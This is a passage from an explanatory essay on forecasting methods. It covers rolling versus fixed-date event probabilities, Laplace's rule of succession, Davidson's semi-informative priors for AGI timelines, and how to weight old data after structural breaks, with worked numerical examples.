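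Krüger and Plett tested the ranges on years left out of the estimation. For German growth, the 80% ranges contained 78% to 81% of outcomes, depending on the version. For US inflation, they contained 78% to 79% in three of the four versions and 72% in the most flexible one. The US forecasters' own 80% ranges for inflation contained 86% of outcomes, but were on average 80% wider than those from a combination of the methods. Past errors therefore gave better estimates of uncertainty than the forecasters did.

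The 1,307 errors in the German sample provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only 32 target years and forecasts for the same year share many of the same surprises. Errors for the pandemic year of 2020 were far outside the usual ranges. This approach also does not produce a forecast for the next 12 months, so it suits users who can work with calendar years.

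### What carries over to event probabilities

The economic studies show that a forecaster should check how much of an old forecast's window has passed and what the forecast includes about that time. The studies' weights average growth rates for neighbouring periods, so they can't be applied to probabilities, which need the hazard-based conversion described earlier.

Suppose, using the same numbers as before, that at the end of September a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance of happening by the end of the year and, if it doesn't, a 4% chance of happening next year. Overlap weighting again gives 3.5% for the next 12 months. If the hazard is constant during next year, the correct figure is 1 − 0.98 × 0.96^(9/12), or 5.0%, which is higher than either input. The 2% covers only the three months still to come, so all of it counts toward the next 12 months, whereas an annual inflation forecast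 made on the same date would still include the price changes since January.

The economists also had long records to learn from. Inflation and growth have a new outcome every quarter, so researchers can estimate how monthly rates vary, how well calibrated past forecast distributions were, and how errors grow as forecasts look further ahead. A one-time milestone that hasn't happened yet has no past outcomes. A forecaster could borrow an error record from other events, but would have to argue that those events are similar enough. For recurring events such as naval clashes, past occurrences provide at least some of this information.

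However, Yetman's test does not depend on outcomes and would also work for a milestone. An organiser could ask the same people on the same day for a fixed-date probability and a 12-month probability, convert the first, and compare the result with the second. This would measure the conversion error, though it couldn't show whether either probability was well calibrated.

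## What it means when time passes and nothing happens

A month in which the event doesn't happen is evidence, and it affects fixed-date and rolling probabilities differently. A fixed-date probability should fall as its window shortens, unless other news raises it. In the running example, assuming a constant hazard, it falls from 30% to 23.5% after six months without the event.

This is consistent with conservation of expected evidence, the principle that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Under this principle, someone who already knows that they will lower a forecast later should lower it now. But the most likely change can still have a predictable direction, because the principle restricts only the average change.

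At month −6, the forecaster gives the event an 8.5% chance of happening within six months. If the event happens in that time, the fixed-date probability rises to 100%. If it doesn't, which is 91.5% likely, the probability falls to 23.5%. The weighted average is 0.085 × 100% + 0.915 × 23.5%, which is 30%. The forecaster can be 91.5% sure that the forecast will fall and still have no reason to lower it in advance, because the small chance of a large rise balances the likely small fall.

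Conservation of expected evidence limits how far a forecaster can expect to move. A probability has at most a 1 in x chance of being x times as high at a later date, because a greater chance would push the average of its possible later values above today's value. For example, a forecaster at 5% who thinks they will more likely than not be at 10% after next year's news should already be above 5%.

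The passage of time alone is no reason to change a forecast if the event can happen only on a set date, such as a candidate's victory in a scheduled election. A month without news is also only weak evidence that an event hasn't happened if news of it would take longer than a month to arrive.

### Why a rolling probability can change predictably

Conservation of expected evidence applies to forecasts of the same claim made at different dates. A rolling forecast addresses a new claim each period because its window moves, so the forecaster can know in advance that the numbers will rise or fall.

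Suppose the hazard in the running example starts at zero and rises in a straight line. The 12-month probability is then 8.5% at month −6 and 16.3% today, and the forecaster could have calculated both on the first day. The rule still holds for a fixed window. At month −6, the probability that the event would happen between today and month 12 was 16.0%. There was a 2.2% chance that the event would happen before today, which would have reduced this probability to zero, and a 97.8% chance that it would not, which raises the probability to 16.3%. The average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is 16.0%.

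Each time the window moves forward by a day, it loses a day at the start and gains one at the end. The rolling probability rises if the forecaster expects a higher hazard on the new day than on the lost one, assuming in each case that no event has happened before that day. If the hazard is constant and known, the forecast stays flat. If the hazard is constant but its level is uncertain, the forecast falls, because days without an event are more likely when the hazard is low and so shift belief towards lower values.

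When the hazard is both uncertain and rising, these effects compete. Let m be the forecaster's average estimate of the hazard and v the variance of that estimate. A quiet interval of length Δ multiplies the weight on each possible hazard λ by 1 − λΔ, which reduces the weight on high values the most and lowers the average by about vΔ. If the hazard itself is rising at an average speed g, then

dm/dt = g − v.

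The estimate rises only if g is larger than v. Under the exponential prior in the running example, m is 1/62 per month today and v is m², so every possible rate would have to grow by about 1.6% a month to keep the estimate level.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, used the example of a late-night bus to show how the two kinds of forecast can diverge. A tourist arrives at a stop at 11:30 p.m. in a city where 60% of routes still run at that hour. If this route is running, one bus will come by midnight, with equal probability in each of the six five-minute intervals. The last column of the table shows a variant with irregular service, in which a running route has a one-in-six chance of a bus in every interval, however long the tourist has waited.

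| Time, with no bus so far | Bus by midnight | Bus in the next 5 minutes | Next 5 minutes, irregular service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:30 | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 11:35 | 56% | 11% | 9.3% |
| 11:45 | 43% | 14% | 7.7% |
| 11:55 | 20% | 20% | 6.3% |

The longer the wait, the less likely it is that the route is running at all, and the lower the chance of a bus by midnight. But if the regular bus is running, it has fewer intervals left to arrive in, so its hazard climbs from one in six to certainty. This increase outweighs the growing doubt about whether the route is running, so the five-minute forecast rises. The irregular service's hazard doesn't climb this way, so its five-minute forecast falls.

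Most people find this difficult. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students one question of each kind, about either the bus or a missing letter that might be in a desk. Only 12 correctly said that the overall chance falls and the chance of immediate success rises, and none gave a correct set of numbers. About two-thirds of the answers treated one of the two probabilities as a fixed property of the desk or the bus system that could not change with what the searcher learned.

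It helped to give people a concrete picture of the alternative. When the researchers described a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, a third of one group of 54 solved the problem, though none of them applied the method to the bus problem. A forecaster can do the same by imagining that the bus will certainly come in one of ten intervals, four of them after midnight, and crossing off each interval as it passes. After one quiet interval, five of the remaining nine are before midnight, which gives the 56% in the table.

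### Laplace's rule without a trial length

If an event has never happened, the time that has passed without it may be the only evidence about its rate. After N trials without the event, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of (N + 1)/(N + 2) that it won't occur in the next trial. If it doesn't, the chance for the trial after that is (N + 2)/(N + 3), and so on. Multiplying these fractions cancels all but the first numerator and the last denominator, so the chance that the event won't occur in any of the next k trials is (N + 1)/(N + k + 1).

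Sevilla and Erdil removed the arbitrary choice of trial length by dividing the T quiet years into ever shorter trials. The next t years then contain Nt/T trials, and the chance that they are all quiet is

(N + 1)/(N + Nt/T + 1).

As N grows, this approaches T/(T + t). The chance that the event happens within the next t years is therefore

t/(T + t).

After ten quiet years, the probability for the next year is 1/11, or 9.1%. After twenty, it is 1/21, or 4.8%.

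A second derivation shows what the rule assumes about the rate λ. Sevilla and Erdil first looked for a prior that stays the same whether the forecaster measures time in days or years, and found that it must be proportional to 1/λ. But if no event has occurred, this prior leaves so much weight on rates near zero that the predicted chance of an event is zero for any window. They therefore added a "virtual success", an imaginary past event, which multiplies the prior by λ and so gives every rate equal weight. The chance of T quiet years at rate λ is exp(−λT), and averaging over all rates gives

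∫exp(−λ(T + t))dλ / ∫exp(−λT)dλ = T/(T + t).

The virtual success makes low rates less likely, so the rule overestimates the risk of an event that was always likely to take a long time. After one week without the event, it gives a 98% chance of the event within the next year. A long enough period without the event outweighs the prior, but Sevilla and Erdil advise against using the rule when the observation period is much shorter than the forecast horizon.

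For an event that has happened before, the time since it last happened is only part of the evidence. In 2022 Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile before 2030. Using only the seven years since the last one, they got 51.7%. Including the two earlier earthquakes, in 2010 and 2014, raised the estimate to 62.2%, while a record of 14 earthquakes since 1906 gave 55.6%. Each observation period began with an earthquake, which they did not count as evidence about the rate because the choice of period guaranteed its inclusion.

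### Which quiet months count in the running example

With an exponential prior, the old 30% forecast is equivalent to having seen 56 quiet months. Six more quiet months have passed since then, which brings the total to 62 and lowers the 12-month probability from 17.6% to 12/74, or 16.2%.

The fixed-date probability falls much further, from 30% to 18/80, or 22.5%. Most of this fall comes from the shorter window. With a known constant hazard, the probability would still fall to 23.5%, so learning about the rate accounts for only one percentage point of the fall.

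The 56 months describe how strongly the forecaster held their beliefs and need not match any real period. Only the time without the event since the forecaster last looked at the evidence is new information. Suppose the event had also failed to happen in the five years before the old forecast. The original forecaster presumably knew this when choosing 30%, so adding those 60 months to the 62 would count them twice. It would also lower the forecast to 12/134, or 9.0%. A colleague's fresh estimate made today would already account for all the time without the event.

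### Forecasts that are always "ten years away"

People often complain that the predicted dates for AI and other long-awaited technologies keep receding. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found that experts and non-experts alike most often predicted AI 15 to 25 years ahead. They could not distinguish the experts' predictions from past ones that had failed. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, reviewed the field's history and found that some of the earliest published predictions supported the impression of widespread over-optimism.

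These records are a reason to distrust the dates, but they don't show that any one forecaster was incoherent. Different people made the predictions, and those who expected a much longer wait may have been less likely to publish a prediction.

Suppose a single forecaster says an event is "ten years away" and means that the median wait is ten years, so the event is as likely to happen within ten years as later. The table shows how the median should change under four beliefs if the only new information is that the event has not happened yet.

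| Initial belief | Median wait at the start | After 10 quiet years | After 20 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain within 20 years, all dates equally likely | 10 years | 5 years | No longer tenable |
| Known hazard, rising in a straight line from zero | 10 years | 4.1 years | 2.4 years |
| Known constant hazard | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Time-invariant Laplace rule, after ten quiet years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |

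A forecaster can coherently keep giving a median wait of ten years if they are sure of a constant hazard of about 6.9% per year. They can also do so if they are unsure of the rate but have other evidence, such as a growing research effort, that raises their estimate of it just enough to offset each year without the event. A forecast date that keeps moving later is not necessarily a mistake. Under the Laplace rule, each year without the event should lengthen the median wait by a year, which makes the median date two years later.

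The charge of irrationality is much stronger if a forecaster claimed to know the remaining steps and roughly when they would end, but still says "ten years" a decade later without reporting any setback. It is also strong if a forecaster claims to be very uncertain about the rate, reports no progress, and never lengthens the predicted wait. To judge either case, we need the forecaster's reasons at each date as well as the numbers.

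A forecaster can update coherently and still be wrong about the hazard. If the hazard really were 6.9% per year, the chance of 30 years without the event would be one in eight, and the chance of 50 would be about 3%. After that long, an outsider should doubt that the hazard was ever that high. The same test works across many technologies. If forecasters give each one a median arrival time of ten years and only a tenth arrive by then, the forecasters were overconfident, even if each of them updated correctly.

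Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024) showed in *Learning about the Long Run* that forecasters who update correctly can still make errors in the same direction for a long time if they don't know the process that generates the data and its features are hard to learn. They use this to explain errors in professional forecasts of interest rates and in the US Congressional Budget Office's forecasts of economic growth. Their 2022 slides of the same title include a warning from Cieslak (2008) that a pattern in past errors may have been much harder to detect at the time. But they also note in the slides that learning in simple models is too fast to explain errors that last for decades. A forecaster who defends a long run of errors as rational should therefore be able to say what was so hard to learn.

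### Davidson's 2021 estimate for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hard case because the effort to build it has varied so much. A quiet year with few researchers and little computing power may be weaker evidence than a quiet year of intensive work.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what someone should believe if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His estimate is now historical, and it deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems were to AGI.

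After 64 annual failures, Laplace's rule with one trial per year gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. But the rule also implies that researchers in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. Davidson replaced the 50% with a central value of 1/300 and a preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100. He based these values on comparisons with other ambitious research, including 11 successful efforts that took a median of 75 years, but considered all the comparisons fairly weak evidence.

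With a first-trial probability of 1/N, one virtual success and n failures so far, the chance of success in the next m trials is

m/(N + n + m − 1).

For N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, this gives 4.2% by 2036. In 1956, the same formula would have given 5.1% for the first 16 years, so 64 years without AGI made little difference. The low first-trial probability has the same effect as having already counted about 300 years without AGI.

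The number of virtual successes determines how firmly the forecaster holds the initial belief. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the initial chance of success is 1/100 per trial. After 100 failures, the estimate falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

Davidson also counted trials by effort. In one version, a trial was a 1% increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI. In another, it was a 1% increase in the most compute, or computing work, anyone had used to develop an AI system. The table gives the resulting chances of AGI by 2036 with a start date of 1956.

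| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The effort-based versions give higher figures because Davidson expected research and compute to keep growing quickly. That growth would fit many more trials between 2021 and 2036 than the number of years alone suggests, so m is larger relative to n and the lack of success so far lowers the forecast less. Starting the count in 2000 raises the forecasts further. With that start date and the high first-trial probability, they are 12% for calendar years, 25% for researcher-years and 28% for compute.

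Davidson's central estimate gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights according to how well each version had predicted the absence of AGI. This gave about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other choices he found plausible gave chances from 1% to 18%.

Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence for a low probability of AGI by 2036. The chance of going 64 years without AGI is 0.1% if the annual probability is 10%, 53% if it is 1%, and 94% if it is 0.1%. Going that long without AGI therefore nearly rules out the 10% rate but does little to distinguish between 1% and 0.1%. In Davidson's framework, anyone who put the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have expected, before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

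The framework assumes that every trial has the same chance of success. Davidson also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. In these models, the chance of success per trial starts very low, rises to a peak, and then slowly declines, so a rolling forecast would rise through the early years without a success. After a few decades, their results were within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

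Davidson thought his near-term probabilities were too high, because the AI systems of 2021 were far less capable than AGI. Counting years without AGI is a poor substitute for such evidence. With the central calendar-year inputs, five more years without AGI would lower the chance for the next year only from 1/364 to 1/369, so even modest evidence about progress could matter more.

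## Discarding old data or giving it less weight

Laplace's rule gives a year without the event in the distant past as much weight as last year, which is right only if the process has stayed the same. A forecaster who thinks it has changed can discard data from before some date or give them less weight. For example, Davidson's count starting in 2000 gave the previous 44 years of AI research a weight of zero.

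Old data bias an estimate if the process has changed, but they also make the estimate less noisy, because there are more observations to average. The best weight balances the two effects.

### Bias and noise

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the current average of some quantity and has n₁ observations from before a break and n₂ from after it. The observations vary independently around the true average for their period with variance s², and the break moved the true average by d. The forecaster gives the average of the old observations a weight of w and the average of the new ones 1 − w.

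An average of n observations has a noise variance of s²/n, and the old average also misses the current value by d. The expected squared error of the combined estimate is therefore

w²(d² + s²/n₁) + (1 − w)²s²/n₂.

Raising w increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest when w(d² + s²/n₁) = (1 − w)s²/n₂, which gives

w = (s²/n₂) / (d² + s²/n₁ + s²/n₂).

With s = 1, 20 old observations, 5 new ones and a shift of 0.5, discarding the old data leaves an error of 1/5, or 0.20. Pooling all 25 observations equally gives the old average a weight of 0.8 and leaves the same error. The best weight for the old average is 0.2/(0.25 + 0.05 + 0.2), or 0.4, which reduces the error to 0.12. The table shows the errors for other shifts.

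| Shift d | Best weight on old average | Error, best weight | Error, weight of 0.4 | Error, equal pooling | Error, discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 2.60 | 0.20 |

Pooling and discarding are equally good when d² = s²/n₁ + s²/n₂, which is when the shift equals the standard error of the difference between the two averages. A significance test at the 5% level would detect a shift of that size only about 17% of the time, so a forecaster who pools all the data until a test finds a break will often keep pooling when discarding would be better.

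The two kinds of error also affect calibration differently. Bias from old data makes the probabilities consistently too high or consistently too low. Noise from a small sample makes them swing from period to period, so the highest tend to be too high and the lowest too low.

Under this formula, the old observations together carry as much weight as n₁/(1 + n₁d²/s²) new ones, which is 3.3 in the example. A longer old record raises this number, but it always stays below s²/d², which is 4 here, so even a thousand old observations would carry slightly less weight than four new ones.

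As the shift or the amount of new data grows, the formula's best weight for the old data approaches zero, which is the same as discarding it. With a shift of 2 and 5 new observations, the best weight is only 0.05 and hardly improves on discarding. With a shift of 0.5 and 50 new observations, the best weight is 0.06, and discarding raises the error only from 0.019 to 0.020.

### Choosing a window

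Economists have studied this trade-off mostly in regression models, which predict one quantity from others. A common practice after a break is to estimate the model only on later data. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that including some data from before the break is often better. They considered estimation windows, which give equal weight to all observations after a starting date and ignore earlier ones.

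Their main results assume that the predictors are independent of the model's errors. Under that assumption, starting the window earlier never reduces the bias, but it may reduce the noise enough to outweigh any added bias. The best window includes a larger share of old data if the break was recent, changed the model's coefficients only slightly, or made the data noisier. If the coefficients changed a lot, or the old data were much noisier than the new, the window should start at the break.

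If volatility jumps but nothing else changes, the calmer years before the jump are still the more precise guide to the average. The forecaster should keep them for estimating the average and use the newer data to judge how far outcomes may fall from it.

Many forecasters use a rolling window, which drops the oldest observation whenever a new one arrives. Ganics and colleagues used a rolling window of 60 quarters. A rolling window limits how long a break can distort the forecasts, but it discards useful data in stable periods.

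### Weights for breaks and drift

A window gives each observation either full weight or none. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, later derived the best weights without that restriction. After a single break in an average, the best weights are equal for all old observations and higher, but also equal, for all new ones. For the example above, their formulas give 0.02 to each old observation and 0.12 to each new one. The 20 old observations together get 0.4, as before.

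Pesaran and colleagues calculated the gains from three methods for a series of 100 observations with a break before the last five. If the shift is half a standard deviation of the noise, the best weights reduce the mean squared forecast error by 10% compared with equal weights. The best window reduces it by 6%, and discarding the old data by 3%. If the shift is two standard deviations, all three reduce it by about 74%. These errors include the noise in the next observation, which no weighting can remove.

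When there have been two breaks, it can be best to give the oldest data more weight than the newest. For example, if the average was slightly below its present level in the first period and far above it in the second, extra weight on the first period offsets the bias from the second. A forecaster would need to know both shifts quite well to use this weighting.

Drift calls for a gradual decline in weight instead of a step. If the average takes a small random step each period, the best weights in a long series are roughly exponential. An observation k periods older than the newest gets a weight proportional to γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is the typical size of a step divided by the standard deviation of the noise, then

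δ = (1 − γ)/√γ.

If the steps are about a tenth the size of the noise, γ is about 0.9. An observation then loses half its weight in six to seven periods, and the weighted average is as noisy as an ordinary average of 19 observations. Faster drift makes γ smaller, so the forecast depends more on the latest data.

Often the forecaster suspects a break but does not know when it happened. For this case Pesaran and colleagues average the weights over all possible break dates, which gives what they call robust weights. Let time run from 0 at the start of the data to 1 at the end, with T observations in total and a break at time b. In a long series, the best weights are close to zero before the break and 1/(T(1 − b)) after it. An observation at time a gets the higher weight only if the break came before a. If every break date is equally likely, its average weight is

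(1/T)∫₀ᵃ db/(1 − b) = −ln(1 − a)/T.

In a series of 100 observations, with weights rescaled to add up to one, the newest observation gets 4.5%, the middle one 0.7% and the tenth-oldest 0.1%. Equal weighting would give each 1%. The formula omits the size of the break because it has little effect on the best weights in a long series. Pesaran and colleagues conclude that dating a break correctly is generally more important than knowing its exact size.

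### How the methods performed

Pesaran and colleagues then tested the methods on simulated data, where the forecaster has to estimate the break. The table gives results for 100 observations with a break before the last five. Each figure is the method's mean squared error divided by the error from weighting all the data equally, so a figure above 1 means the method made forecasts worse.

| Method | Shift of 0.5 standard deviations | Shift of 2 standard deviations |
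|---|---|---|
| Best weights, true break known | 0.893 | 0.256 |
| Best weights, break estimated | 1.022 | 0.320 |
| Discarding data before the estimated break | 1.039 | 0.319 |
| Robust weights | 0.953 | 0.775 |
| Averaging forecasts over many windows | 0.965 | 0.830 |

For the small shift, a forecaster who estimated the break and discarded the earlier data did worse than one who ignored the break, and the robust weights did better than both. For the large shift, discarding the earlier data was nearly as good as knowing the true break, and the robust weights discounted that data too little. Using outside knowledge to restrict the possible break dates to roughly the last quarter of the data improved the robust weights' results a great deal, to 0.912 for the small shift and 0.473 for the large one.

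A test on real data covered GDP growth in nine industrial economies from 1994 to 2009. The model predicted growth from the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, a relationship that earlier studies had found unstable. For forecasts one quarter ahead, averaged across countries by the size of their economies, the robust weights reduced the mean squared error by about 10% compared with equal weights. Discarding data from before the estimated breaks raised the error by 11%.

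The gains were smaller over the four-quarter horizon, the closest to a 12-month rolling forecast. The robust weights reduced the error by only 3%, which was not statistically significant, while discarding old data raised it by 8%. Results also varied by period. From 2001 to 2006, four-quarter forecasts made with the robust weights were 32% worse than those made with equal weights.

The results of exponential discounting depended heavily on how the researchers chose the discount rate. When they estimated a separate rate for each country, the error in the one-quarter forecasts was 2.6 times that of equal weighting. When they averaged the rates across countries, the error was 12% lower than with equal weighting, slightly better than with the robust weights. But even the averaged rate made the four-quarter forecasts 45% worse. Fitting a discount rate to one short series is therefore risky.

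### Discounted event counts

The same idea applies to records of events. Suppose an event happened twice in the first 20 years of a record and twice in the last three. The old rate is 0.1 per year and the recent rate is 0.67, so the forecast for next year depends heavily on how much weight the old years get.

A power prior raises the likelihood of the old data, meaning the probability of those data at each possible rate, to a power a between 0 and 1. If the rate λ is constant within a period of T years, the likelihood of n events is proportional to λⁿexp(−λT). Raising it to the power a gives

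λ^(an) exp(−aλT),

which is the likelihood of an events in aT years. The forecaster therefore multiplies both the number of old events and the number of old years by a, then adds the recent data at full weight. If the prior before any data is proportional to 1/λ, and the discounted totals are N events in E years, the chance of at least one event in the next year is

1 − (E/(E + 1))^N.

| Weight on each old year | Events counted | Years counted | Chance of an event next year |
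|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 23 | 15.7% |
| 1/2 | 3 | 13 | 19.9% |
| 1/5 | 2.4 | 7 | 27.4% |
| 1/10 | 2.2 | 5 | 33.0% |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 43.8% |

Even a small weight on the old years matters because there are many of them. At a weight of one tenth, they add two years to the three recent ones and reduce the forecast by almost 11 percentage points. A common mistake is to discount the old events but not the old years. That would give 2.4 events in 23 years and a forecast of 9.7%, which is lower than the forecast with all the old data at full weight.

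The apparently much higher recent rate is a weak reason to discard the old years. If the rate had been constant for all 23 years, there would be an 8.5% chance that at least two of the four events fell in the last three. The evidence for a change is even weaker if the forecaster noticed the cluster first and then chose three years as the recent period. A separate reason to expect a change, such as a new patrol policy, would justify giving the old years less weight.

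With so few events, the forecast also depends on the initial prior, and it depends on it more as the old data get less weight. Adding Sevilla and Erdil's virtual success raises the forecast from 27.4% to 36.5% when the old years count at one fifth, and from 43.8% to 57.8% when the forecaster discards them.

In the running example, with an exponential prior, the old 30% forecast is equivalent to 56 quiet months, and the six quiet months since then bring the 12-month probability to 16.2%. If the forecaster now trusts the old forecast only half as much, raising its prior to the power of one half reduces the 56 months to 28, and the 12-month probability rises to 12/46, or 26.1%.

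Discarding the old forecast altogether leaves only the six quiet months as evidence, and the probability rises to 12/18, or 66.7%, even though nothing has happened to make the event more likely. The figure is this high because the prior treats all rates as equally likely, including very high ones. A forecaster who discards an old forecast therefore needs other evidence to replace it, such as the record of similar events.

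### When the size of the shift is unknown

The best weight depends on d, which the forecaster rarely knows, so any particular weight looks arbitrary. Estimating d from the data helps little when new data are scarce. In the example with 20 old and 5 new observations, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.5, as large as the shift itself. The observed difference would lie between 0 and 1 about two-thirds of the time. The formula gives a weight of 0.80 for a difference of 0 and 0.16 for a difference of 1.

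Pesaran and Timmermann found the same problem in simulations. One of their methods estimated the break and then used the theory to calculate how much old data to include. It generally did slightly worse than discarding everything before the estimated break, because errors in the estimated date and size of the break made the calculation inaccurate.

The weight doesn't have to be exact, however. The expected squared error is a quadratic function of w, so it rises equally on either side of the best weight. Any weight between zero and twice the best one therefore gives a lower expected error than discarding the old data, and half the best weight achieves three-quarters of the possible improvement. In the example, a weight of 0.2 gives an error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 at the best weight and 0.20 from discarding. A forecaster who is unsure can choose a weight on the low side with little loss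 of accuracy.

The forecaster can also consider several possible shifts instead of settling on a single value. For any fixed weight, the expected error depends on d only through d², so the formula requires only the average of d² over those shifts. For example, if no shift and a shift of 0.71 are equally likely, the average of d² is 0.25 and the best fixed weight is again 0.4. The weight still involves judgement, but it now follows from a stated belief about how much such processes change, which others can dispute or check against similar series.

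**Testing on past forecasts.** If there are enough past outcomes, the forecaster can check which window of data would have given the best forecasts. Pesaran and Timmermann set aside the last quarter of the data. For each possible starting date, they forecast every period in that quarter using only earlier data, and then chose the starting date with the smallest average squared error. This method doesn't require an estimate of the break's size, and one version doesn't require an estimate of its date either.

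**Averaging over windows.** Another method is to make a forecast using the data from each possible starting date onward, then average the forecasts. The newest observations are in every window and the oldest are in only a few, so an observation's influence declines with age. The table shows how these methods performed in Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations with 100 observations. The breaks came after the 75th observation, and each figure is again the mean squared error relative to using all the data.

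| Change after observation 75 | Discarding before estimated break | Best window on past forecasts | Averaging over windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.017 | 1.032 | 1.030 |
| Small change in one coefficient | 0.863 | 0.828 | 0.791 |
| Large change in the same coefficient | 0.400 | 0.559 | 0.563 |
| Fourfold rise in the noise | 1.207 | 1.030 | 1.038 |

Averaging worked best for the small change and discarding for the large one. When only the noise increased, discarding raised the error by 21%, as expected from the theory. When there was no break, both alternatives raised the error by about 3%, a small increase given the protection they offer against breaks.

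The past-forecast method did poorly on the large late change partly because every window it could use contained at least ten observations from before the break, and most contained many more. The method needed 25 observations for testing and at least 10 more for estimation, so no window could start after the 65th observation. Any method that relies on past performance will have this difficulty with a very recent break.

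### Adaptive windows

Recent methods let the length of the window change as new data arrive. In *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, Li, Lyu and Wang (2026) look for the longest recent window with no clear sign of a break. They compare the estimate from each candidate window with estimates from shorter ones, scoring both on the shorter window's data. If the longer window's estimate fits those data much worse, they reject the longer window. The method therefore keeps old data unless the evidence justifies discarding them.

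The method uses a bootstrap to set the cutoff for how much worse the fit can be. It draws many random samples from the data in the shorter window, calculates a new estimate from each, and measures how much worse that estimate fits the original data. The cutoff is the 90th percentile of these differences, so a longer window fails only if its estimate fits worse than ordinary sampling variation would explain.

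Li and colleagues applied the method to daily losses on the S&P 500 share index, with forecasts from the end of 2006 to October 2025. They forecast a level that losses should exceed on only a small share of days, and the average loss on those days. The new method had an average forecast score of 2.264, where lower is better. An earlier adaptive method that didn't use the bootstrap scored 2.315, compared with 2.357 for a fixed window of 250 days, 2.417 for one of 750 days and 2.445 for all past data.

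The earlier adaptive method did better than the new one during the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, and a 750-day window did slightly better than the new one during the 2025 tariff episode. In simulations, the new method was best after sudden breaks, but a fixed 250-day window did slightly better by some measures when the average followed a random drift.

*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) presents a method for choosing windows for models that summarise many economic series in a few common factors. The method first makes a reference forecast from a longer window, allowing the model's coefficients to change linearly over time. It then chooses the rolling window whose forecast is closest to that reference.

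Djogbenou tested the method only on simulated data. With 100 periods and 100 series, after a sudden break, the typical forecast error (root mean squared error) was 0.46 times the error from using all the data. The ratio was 0.57 under gradual change and 1.02 with no change. The simulated changes were large, however, and smaller ones would leave less room for improvement. In the sudden break, the effect of the common factor tripled and the model's constant term rose by four times the standard deviation of the noise.

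All of these methods need a long record of outcomes. Li and colleagues had more than 4,700 daily forecasts to compare, but a forecaster with four events in 23 years has almost nothing to test a weight against. That forecaster could estimate a common discount from many similar kinds of event, or report the range of forecasts that reasonable weights produce. In the event-count example, weights from one tenth to one half give forecasts between 20% and 33%. Weights for old expert forecasts and early measurements of AI capabilities are hard to choose for the same reason.

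### When discarding is right

Discarding old data is the right choice if the definition of the event has changed and the forecaster cannot recount the data under the new definition. Suppose a question about naval clashes used to count only gunfire and now also counts ramming. The old total leaves out ramming, and giving it less weight would not add the missing incidents. If the old records describe each incident in enough detail, the forecaster should recount them and keep them.

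The same applies to faulty measurement. If a monitoring service missed an unknown share of incidents for two years, its low count for those years is little help in estimating the true rate. The forecaster should remove both the two years and the events recorded in them, because keeping the years would treat missing reports as evidence that few incidents occurred. If the service is known to have caught about half of the incidents, the forecaster can keep the recorded events and count the two years as one year of observation.

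After a known change of regime, whether to discard old data depends on how much new data there is. If the shift is at least one standard deviation of the noise, the entire old record is worth less than one new observation. With 50 new observations, its best weight would be below 2%, so the forecaster can drop it and not have to justify a weight. With only two or three new observations, even a largely obsolete record can improve the estimate.

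## Pooling judgements made on different dates

A count of naval clashes in 2015 includes none of the clashes in 2020, so a forecaster can add the two counts. But someone forecasting in June usually takes into account everything they knew in January, including their January forecast. Methods that weight old data can therefore go wrong when the old data are judgements.

### Counting the same evidence twice

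Suppose 60 people give an event a 10% chance. News then breaks that justifies raising the forecast to 20%, and 40 other people, who know both the news and the earlier evidence, answer 20%. The average of all 100 forecasts is 14%, but the right answer is 20%, because the 40 have allowed for everything the 60 knew. The average is too low because it counts the earlier evidence twice. It would still be 14% with ten times as many people in each group.

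The same problem arises among people who answer on the same day. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* explains that a simple average gives too much weight to the information that judges share and too little to what each knows privately. According to *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), the resulting bias does not shrink as the crowd grows.

If some of the 60 forecasters knew something that the 40 did not, their forecasts should still get some weight. An earlier answer is less likely to add information when the same person has answered again, because people seldom lose the information behind their first answer. A forecaster's own earlier answers are therefore the first to consider removing.

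### When an older answer still helps

People's answers are noisy, so someone who considers the same evidence twice may give two different probabilities. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) cites earlier research suggesting that the average of one person's two guesses can be more accurate than a single guess.

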